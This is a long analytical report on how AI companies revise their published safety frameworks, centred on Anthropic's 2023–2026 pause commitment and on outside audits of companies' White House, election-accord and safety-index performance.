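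A redline is a copy of the new document with every edit marked, so readers can see what changed without trusting the company's summary. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for its largest, the change to version 3.0. Zhu traced one of these five revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, which covered 61 commitments and made five material changes. The redline marked all five changes, while Anthropic's changelog and version history omitted two of them on a strict reading and one on a lenient reading.

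Redlines have their own weakness because they mark every edit, however minor. This one marked fifteen passages, six of which were editorial, such as a new date. Readers had to work out which of the other nine mattered, and nothing Anthropic published gave the direction of two of the five changes. Zhu still gives redlined revisions a silent rate of zero because readers can see every edit. Under the strict definition used elsewhere, which requires the account to show the direction, those two changes would count as partly announced. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text, which would avoid this problem.

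Checking a company's account of what it changed in a framework requires the earlier versions. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements, has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so readers have no way to confirm the listed changes.

### Edits without a new version

Some edits don't appear in a changelog because the company doesn't issue a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same version name. Most of the differences were harmless, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link. The two material ones were both in Meta's framework, which changed in March 2025 but remained version 1.1. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The replacement dropped "match or", so a model that only matched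 the most capable ones was no longer covered. The other edit changed the condition for stopping a release from the model contributing to "a catastrophic outcome" to it contributing to "a threat scenario".

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a public log of such edits called the AI Policy Watchtower. It covers AI companies' policies more broadly than Zhu's collection and includes unannounced changes. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the group noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of its 2023 White House commitments from its transparency page, apparently without notice. These included the pledges to share information about risks and to research bias. Deleting a pledge from a web page leaves outsiders unsure whether the company still considers itself bound, because the deletion doesn't necessarily withdraw the pledge.

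*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article about the log, concludes that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project, which keeps the log, campaigns for stricter rules. The log records changes and violations, so it can't show how often companies leave a commitment alone or keep it under pressure. It is most useful for catching a specific edit soon after it happens. Zhu's method is slower but also counts unchanged commitments, so it can be used to calculate a rate.

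### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu, the only human coder, then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Other runs of Claude served as the independent checks. Anthropic, one of the companies under study, makes Claude, so a check by people, or at least by another developer's model, would be more convincing. Others can run such a check because Zhu has published the texts, codes and instructions.

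The models agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but much less on how fully the company had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Two Claude models that had taken no part in the earlier coding scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes when classifying changes as announced, partly announced or silent.

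Nearly all of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. That distinction determines the strict rate, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings appears only under the strict reading. The headline figure is more robust than the gap. On the sample the two models coded, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

Earlier in the study, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined 249 disputed commitments after the first review and moved many of them from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because partly announced commitments also count as silent under that measure. Zhu reports these changes openly, and they went against the study's main argument, but the lenient rate needs to be treated with caution because it fell 23 points on a second reading.

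The result also depends on how finely one divides a document. Suppose Larkfield drops its tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, and its changelog doesn't mention testing. This is one silent change if the three tests count as one commitment, and three if they count separately. Zhu also tried counting by section instead, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate then fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

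The evidence that companies are vaguer about weakenings comes from only eight revisions. A standard test puts the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about 2%, but it treats every change as independent. Companies were vaguer about weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. If either direction were equally likely, at least seven would show this pattern about 3.5% of the time. Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI's revision, for example, contained only two strengthenings. The finding is plausible, but more revisions are needed to confirm it.

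Nobody has measured the silent revision rate for comparable documents in other industries either, so it is unclear whether two-thirds is unusually high. The rate for bank policies or hospital protocols might be at least as high.

### Learning and weakening as explanations

Companies say they revise their frameworks because they learn. Google DeepMind (2024) called its first version "exploratory" and expected it to change significantly with use, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still describes the research behind it as early. Some revisions fit this explanation. Version 3.1 added lower warning levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, and only 6 of its 16 changes to existing commitments weakened them. OpenAI explained in its changelog that it would stop judging safeguards by repeating capability tests on the protected model, which it now considered a "flawed approach",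 and would instead assess each safeguard separately.

Google DeepMind's removal of "2x" is harder to explain this way. The company may have found that nobody can measure the pace of AI research well enough to tell when it has doubled, but it could have said so. At least one competitor thought a number was possible. Five months earlier, OpenAI had set a similar threshold, under which a model is Critical if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

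Dropping a numerical limit is sometimes an improvement, though. In June 2026, xAI removed its limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. Zhu counts this as a weakening, and it does make xAI harder to hold to account. But the limit was lax and critics doubted that the test was relevant, so xAI may well have been right to drop it. Its mistake was to replace the limit with general criteria for "acceptable" risk that outsiders can't apply.

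If companies' early frameworks were vague because the companies didn't yet know enough, later versions should be more definite. Zhu found several changes that removed numbers from triggers and thresholds, and far more changes that weakened the frameworks than strengthened them. This supports the argument from incentives, but not conclusively, because Zhu didn't measure how close each company's models were to the thresholds when it revised its framework.

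OpenAI's next revision will be a better test. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document when it announced that its Astra model might have reached that level. Comparing the two versions will show whether the duty to halt development at Critical survives. If it doesn't, the comparison won't show whether OpenAI had found a better rule or the old one had become too burdensome to keep.

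Comparing texts also cannot show how a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public document. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three councils that could review safety decisions, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet, but if they stopped, an outsider could no longer say that the company had broken a published commitment. Similarly, xAI could have hired no outside testers under its February draft and hired them for every model since August 2025, and neither document would be any different.

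## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause is the oldest if-then commitment in any AI company's safety framework, and the company has kept every version of it online. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause when its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise and kept a narrower one, which depends on what its competitors do. Nine months later it delayed a training run anyway, and presented the delay as voluntary.

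| Version | In force from | What triggers a stop | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Its models advance faster than its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level | Pause scaling or delay deployment |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic can't put in place at once | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
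| 3.0 | February 2026 | A "highly capable" model, and either a clear lead over competitors or strong evidence that they are all safe | Delay "as needed" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, with a new definition of "highly capable" | The same; in other cases, "strongly consider pausing" |

### How the promise loosened before 2026

Anthropic kept the commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in 2024. In the changelog, it said it was still committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But it changed several of the rules that determined when the commitment would apply.

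Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help automatically needed stricter safeguards. Under version 2.0, this ability became a "checkpoint" that led only to further evaluation and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that it wasn't dangerous enough at that level to justify the safeguards. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Instead, its staff had to argue, from whatever evidence they had, that a model was far enough from the thresholds.

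Version 1.0 had also required a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning while models were still below the danger level by a factor of six in scale. Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence, and it removed the factor of six.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. This was a reasonable point about the science, but dropping the promise weakened the pause, because a company can't fall short of a requirement that doesn't exist. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, promises to stop if a model breaks into thirty networks and "fourth-level safeguards" aren't ready. If Larkfield never writes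 down what those safeguards are, nobody can show that it should have stopped. Anthropic says it intentionally left its fourth level and above "largely undefined", hoping to fill in the details later.

Two months after that, Anthropic narrowed its third level of security so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that criminals seeking a biological weapon were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could carry out a theft. It activated its third-level safeguards the same month. Anthropic had not changed its promise to stop, but it now needed less protection to avoid having to stop.

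### The promise to delay that remains

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models be able to make a strong case that not even a leading state could steal them and cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and report on progress. A missing safeguard was previously a reason to stop, but if the safeguard is only a recommendation, Anthropic can now describe the gap in a Risk Report and continue.

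An appendix contains the remaining promises to delay. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically accelerate research, and only in two situations. The table shows how they would apply to Larkfield, which has just built such a model, and its rival Brightwater.

| What Larkfield knows about Brightwater | What Larkfield must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Brightwater won't have a similar model soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
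| Strong evidence that Brightwater has a similar model and can argue strongly that it is safe | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as Brightwater's, as far as it can tell |
| Brightwater has a similar model with weak safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Brightwater has a similar model, and Larkfield can't tell how good the safeguards are | No duty to delay |

The third row is the case that worries Anthropic most. It wrote in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. If Anthropic went ahead mainly because competitors' models made the danger unavoidable, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, would still have to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic would also have to explain the comparison with competitors' models and describe what it had done to warn the public and press for regulation.

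The second row becomes harder to satisfy as the number of competitors grows, because the evidence must cover all of them. Suppose that five companies have or will soon have highly capable models, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong case for safety. The chance that all five can do so is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Because one careless competitor is enough to cancel the duty, it would apply only about a third of the time even in a fairly careful industry. In practice it would apply less often, since Anthropic would also need strong evidence about every company.

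Uncertainty also has a different effect than before. The 2024 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from the thresholds, so doubt was a reason to add safeguards. Under the appendix, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has evidence, so doubt about competitors leaves it free to continue. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and says it will use its best judgement.

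### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic's first definition of "highly capable" was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found this ambiguous because it could have meant either twice the progress or twice the researchers' productivity. In April 2026, in version 3.1, Anthropic changed the definition to require one of two things. Either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress had doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause.

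A footnote explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and also make their methods three times as efficient. Together these give an "effective" increase of

3 × 3 = 9

Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one, so the increase would be

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the annual figure gives 18, which would lead to declaring the threshold crossed far too early. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough either, because twice the research effort may not produce twice the progress.

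This definition is more exact than the old one, but it may be harder for outsiders to apply. They can study the old comparison period, 2018 to 2024, but nobody can observe the new baseline, which is the progress that Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to AI research. That baseline becomes more hypothetical as AI does more of the research.

Version 3.1 also added a sentence saying that, where the appendix imposes no delay, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic explained that it had always been free to pause and was only making this clearer. The sentence is useful as a statement of attitude, but no outsider could show that the company had failed to strongly consider a pause.

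Version 3.2, also from April, gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewer. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 followed in July. Anthropic's notes on versions 3.2 and 3.3 mention no change to the promises to delay. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, groups the policy changes since the previous report under five headings, none of which concerns these promises. The wording may still have changed, because the headings also omit the new sentence about pausing.

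### What became firmer

Risk Reports have a publication schedule, so outsiders can check whether they appear on time. Anthropic also gave itself 30 days to publish a discussion of any internally used model that could pose significant new risks, including any model that does large-scale research on its own. A policy that covered only releases would let a company use a dangerous model privately for months without telling anyone. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that a model qualifies, so a late determination also delays the deadline.

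Anthropic's rules bar outside reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers from having close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board, and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish any criticism. When Anthropic introduced these rules, it said that none of its models yet required a review, though it was running trials.

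The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains dated goals, which Anthropic doesn't treat as binding. One was to build an internal system by 1 January 2027 that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. This was real safety work, finished early, but Anthropic both set the test and judged the result.

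Anthropic's firmer duties are mostly to assess, disclose and explain, while its duty to stop became much looser. Readers may learn more about the danger from Risk Reports than they would have from the old promise to pause, but the reports don't require Anthropic to stop in response.

The disclosure rules have also changed since February. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share the full reports with all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, which could be a smaller group.

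### Anthropic's reasons

The first of several reasons Anthropic gave for the change was that thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

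Ambiguous results are a good reason to distrust a simple pass mark, but a weaker reason to remove the duty to stop, since a company can respond to them by assuming the worst, as Anthropic had done when it activated its third-level safeguards. Part of Anthropic's concern was that uncertain results persuaded nobody, when it had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince governments and competitors to act.

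Anthropic also argued that one company couldn't build the safeguards that the most advanced models would need. It cited a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which set out levels of protection for model weights. RAND judged the highest level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. When Anthropic wrote the first policy, it hoped that governments would recognise the danger by the time models became this capable. Instead, Anthropic wrote, governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

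Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to pause indefinitely if the required safeguards proved impossible. To critics, that is when a promise to pause matters, and withdrawing it beforehand defeats its purpose. But Anthropic made the promise in the hope that governments would help, and keeping it is a different matter without that help. Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly at least left outsiders better informed than keeping an empty one would have.

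Anthropic's last reason was competition. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Larkfield and Brightwater faced the same problem when each could profit by breaking its promise, but Anthropic argued that pausing alone would harm the public as well as the company.

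Whether a pause by Anthropic alone would be useless depends partly on how much competitors copy the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. If this works as well as he believes, a pause might spread too.

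Amodei answers that the race works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that it would lose that position in a long pause. A company can also copy a new safety test at little cost, but it would have to give up revenue to copy a pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them does little to make up for a faster race.

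### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics of the change argued that Anthropic had led readers and its own staff to expect an unconditional promise. Some of the best evidence for this is Anthropic's own statement in version 3.0 that its previous policy had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Amodei's remark about recruits suggests that some people joined partly because of what the company had promised, although he doesn't say that the pause was among the practices that attracted them.

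Anthropic's description of its old policy makes it sound more unconditional than it was. Version 2.2 had a marginal-risk clause that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. A careful reader could therefore have known that competition might weaken the promise. Version 3.0 went further by removing the general duty regardless of what competitors did.

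Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version at Anthropic, gave a fuller defence under his own name. He accepted that it had been easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and argued that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. This last point has some support, since Anthropic had found that testing every three months led teams to run frequent evaluations instead of improving them. But that was a problem with the testing schedule, which Anthropic fixed in 2024 without giving up the pause.

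According to the public record, Anthropic used its right to revise the policy to withdraw the commitment to pause, following its own procedure, before any case arose in which it had to pause and didn't. This settles one part of the dispute, because Anthropic withdrew its promise, in the sense used earlier, rather than breaking it.

Anthropic's only duty about timing is to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 on that day, 24 February. People who relied on the promise to pause therefore had no time to object, change jobs or press for a law before Anthropic withdrew it. A promise that a company can withdraw without notice offers little protection when keeping it would lose the company money. People who read "we will pause" as protection against commercial pressure had overestimated the promise, and Anthropic had given them reason to.

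The timing also gives the critics some support, because Anthropic changed the policy as its models were approaching one of the policy's thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so depended on more subjective assessments than it liked.

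But crossing that threshold wouldn't necessarily have forced a pause. Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them, and it had already written a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. The safeguards it feared it couldn't achieve were for higher levels, and it said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching those levels. Anthropic may therefore have been avoiding a burdensome duty or correcting a plan it no longer believed in, and the timing fits both explanations. It was at least open about the central change, though by Zhu's count its long account left many smaller changes unclear.

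### The delay and waiting period of November 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer and that companies must slow down so that safety work could keep up. In his second essay, on 30 November, he announced what Anthropic itself would do.

Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company would use the time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects including alignment. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026),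 Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company had gone public only eleven days earlier, so the decision also affected new shareholders.

The second measure concerns using AI to build better AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow. For a much stronger model, Amodei suggested that the law might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's trial period.

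Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Existing models remained available.

| Decision | What an outsider would need to know | Can an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | The original start date, the actual start date and the reason for the difference | Not without inside access |
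| Wait 14 days before a new model helps to build the next | When the wait began, and what staff used the model for during it | Not without inside access |
| Pause general releases of new advanced models | Whether Anthropic releases one | Mostly, if "advanced" is clear |

Checking the length of the delay depends on facts that only the company has. If Anthropic had planned to start a training run on 20 November, starting on 1 January, 42 days later, would meet the promise exactly. If it had planned to start on 30 November, it would have to wait until 11 January. Outsiders can't see the planned or actual start date. Large training runs also start late for ordinary reasons, such as missing chips or faulty software, and outsiders can't distinguish these delays from one made for safety.

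The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Someone would have to decide whether it begins when training ends or when employees first use the model, and which uses count as improving future AI. A ban on letting the model design training methods is much narrower than a ban on letting it write any code for the research team. Outsiders could answer most of these questions if they could see usage records, and Anthropic already plans to keep central records of its critical development work. The METR evaluators who now have access similar to an employee's may be able to see these records, which would make both decisions easier to verify than they are from the public announcement.

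As Amodei explained them, none of these measures followed from the appendix's two promises to delay. He didn't say that Anthropic had a clear lead or that its competitors were all safe. He called the measures voluntary first steps, "which we hope to formalize over time". If Anthropic starts the run in December, it will contradict its chief executive's public statement but won't necessarily break its policy.

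The delay also complicates the argument that a company can't slow down unless its competitors do. Anthropic slowed down on its own, though only for weeks, while the pause it had promised and then withdrawn could have lasted years. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless their safety and security improve to match. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, but it would apply to every company. Anthropic's Roadmap sets a date for developing the idea, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to have a policy framework on the pace of development by then. Outsiders can easily check whether it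 publishes one on time.

### Whether precision made the promise harder to keep

Some of the precise rules in Anthropic's first policy were hard to keep. The company missed the three-month testing interval by three days and failed to design some of its tests around the sixfold buffer. Both rules were exact enough for Anthropic to identify its own shortfalls, and it loosened both in the next version. This fits the worry that companies that write exact rules expose themselves to criticism that companies with vaguer rules avoid.

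Anthropic's commitment to pause had a clear consequence, but the company never fully defined the higher thresholds that would trigger it or the safeguards it required. The main difficulty was that Anthropic had promised to keep risk acceptable even when competitors didn't. Keeping that promise would have been just as hard if it had been worded vaguely, although Anthropic could more easily have claimed to be complying. By the company's own account, imprecision was part of the problem, because nobody could say definitively whether a model had crossed a threshold.

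The precise wording did make the withdrawal easy to see, because anyone can compare the old duty to pause with the two conditional promises that replaced it. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 only to "take safety seriously as capabilities grow", it could have changed its plans in the same way without revising the text, and critics would have had no revision to cite. The visibility had some value even though it didn't save the promise. Anthropic had to explain itself in public, and within six weeks it had added the sentence about pausing in other circumstances.

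The case also fits the incentive argument's prediction that the test would become more exact while the duty to stop became weaker. In 2026 Anthropic defined the automation of research more carefully than before, but made its response depend on competitors. A single company can't show what caused this, because there is no otherwise identical company that made a vaguer promise in 2023, and Anthropic's competitors' positions, the political climate and its own understanding of the risks all changed over the same period. The case does show that a clear promise can survive several revisions and still be dropped before the situation it was written for arrives.

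## Audits of promises kept and missed

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before any case tested it. Many other promises by AI companies have come due, and researchers have checked whether the companies kept them. Most of these checks rely on what companies publish about themselves, so they measure disclosure more directly than conduct.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough audit is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the seven companies that accepted the eight White House commitments in July 2023, eight more companies that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

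The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues therefore used their wording to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. For the commitment on research into social risks, for example, the four indicators were whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. Each indicator had its own test. A company passed the one on trust and safety only if its documents named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

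Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 scores, or 76%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both had answered yes at random half the time. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

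| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The published paper's abstract gives the average as 54%, while other versions give 52% or 53%. The scores in the table average 52.5% (252 ÷ 480), so the differences are trivial.

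Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and eleven companies met none.

### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator if they found no public document showing that it had done what it promised. A zero could therefore mean that the company broke the promise or that it kept it without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their own models. Companies also have a good reason not to describe in detail how they protect their model weights, since that could help thieves.

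Suppose that ten of the sixteen companies protect their weights well, and that five of those ten describe their protections in public. An audit of public documents would give the other eleven companies a zero, although five of them had kept their promise. The real number of companies that protect their weights well without saying so is unknown. Some of the zeros may also mean little. Wang and colleagues point out that several signatories mostly don't develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

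But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

Finding no public disclosure is much stronger evidence of a broken promise when the promise was to publish. OpenAI, the highest scorer, got zeros on two items, reporting its flagship model's limitations and reporting the uses the model was suited to. If the search was thorough and the test was fair, OpenAI reported neither.

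A point doesn't always show that a company did much. The average for watermarking and similar marks was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, which they earned by agreeing to give the institute access to their models. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

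The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. King and Lenox had the same difficulty with Responsible Care, but this study has no scores for companies that never signed.

There is some evidence that the commitments made companies more open. FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, reported that Google published a progress update in 2023 and Salesforce published one in 2024. Salesforce said it had improved its red-teaming and reduced toxic output in one feature.

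### Promises about the 2024 elections

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI-generated content in elections. They made eight commitments, including to detect such content, label it, educate the public and be transparent about their efforts. A year later, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, rated what the companies had done in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

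Wang and colleagues searched for evidence, whereas the Brennan Center relied on companies' own reports of their progress, which they had three chances to give. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signatories in May 2024, and about 85% gave him some information. That September, companies could submit updates for publication on the accord's website, and fewer than half did. In December, the Brennan Center asked all 27 companies for more information, and twelve replied.

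For each of the three occasions, the Brennan Center rated every commitment as met, partly met or not met, and then gave each company its best rating from the three. It took the companies' statements as true. The review's methods appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), shows that every "not met" rating was based on missing reporting. In 65.5% of these cases, the company had submitted no report, and in the rest, its report skipped the commitment.

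The ratings also depended on how well a company described its work. In its update for the website, Google wrote that it supported "media literacy efforts", and the Brennan Center rated its commitment to educate the public as partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google listed election information panels on several of its services, €25 million for media literacy and support for a fund for fact-checkers, and got the top rating for the same commitment. Google's work was probably the same in both cases, but the letter described it in more detail.

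As with the White House commitments, a company's failure to disclose is stronger evidence of a broken promise if it had promised to disclose. The signatories had promised transparency to the public, so those that never reported anything broke at least that commitment. Six companies reported on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election. This doesn't show the companies kept their promises, since the elections might have gone the same way without the accord.

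### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Wang and colleagues and the Brennan Center checked whether companies had kept their promises, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses whether companies' practices are good enough. The institute, which organised the conference behind the Asilomar principles, published this edition in July 2026, and it was still the latest in early December.

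The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area scores.

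| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
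| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and no company got more than a C+ overall. The December scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Small changes between editions mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in the table of grades because its score fell by 0.03 points, though the same report's text still gives it a C+. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel.

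By Wang and colleagues' count, OpenAI kept 83% of its White House commitments and Meta kept 67%, but here OpenAI got a C and Meta a D+. These results are compatible because a company can keep most of its promises and still do badly if the promises required little of it.

The index's best-known finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or cancelled earlier promises to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel called this "moving the goalposts" and said that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. In the full report, the claim about undermining frameworks comes from one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. Another comment is about the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model. The report also says that Google DeepMind had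 "effectively voided" the promises to pause in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also retreated.

This finding therefore rests on experts' readings of successive policy texts. It concerns promises that companies withdrew or loosened, and is not evidence that any company carried on after reaching a point where it had to pause. For Meta, it fits Zhu's discovery that "Do not release" had become "Deploy with mitigations". It is weaker for OpenAI, because the framework the panel graded still required the company to halt development at the Critical level.

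The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and some of its indicators reflect that. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. These have little to do with how safely a company tests its models, but they are only two of 37 indicators, so they can't explain the low grades.

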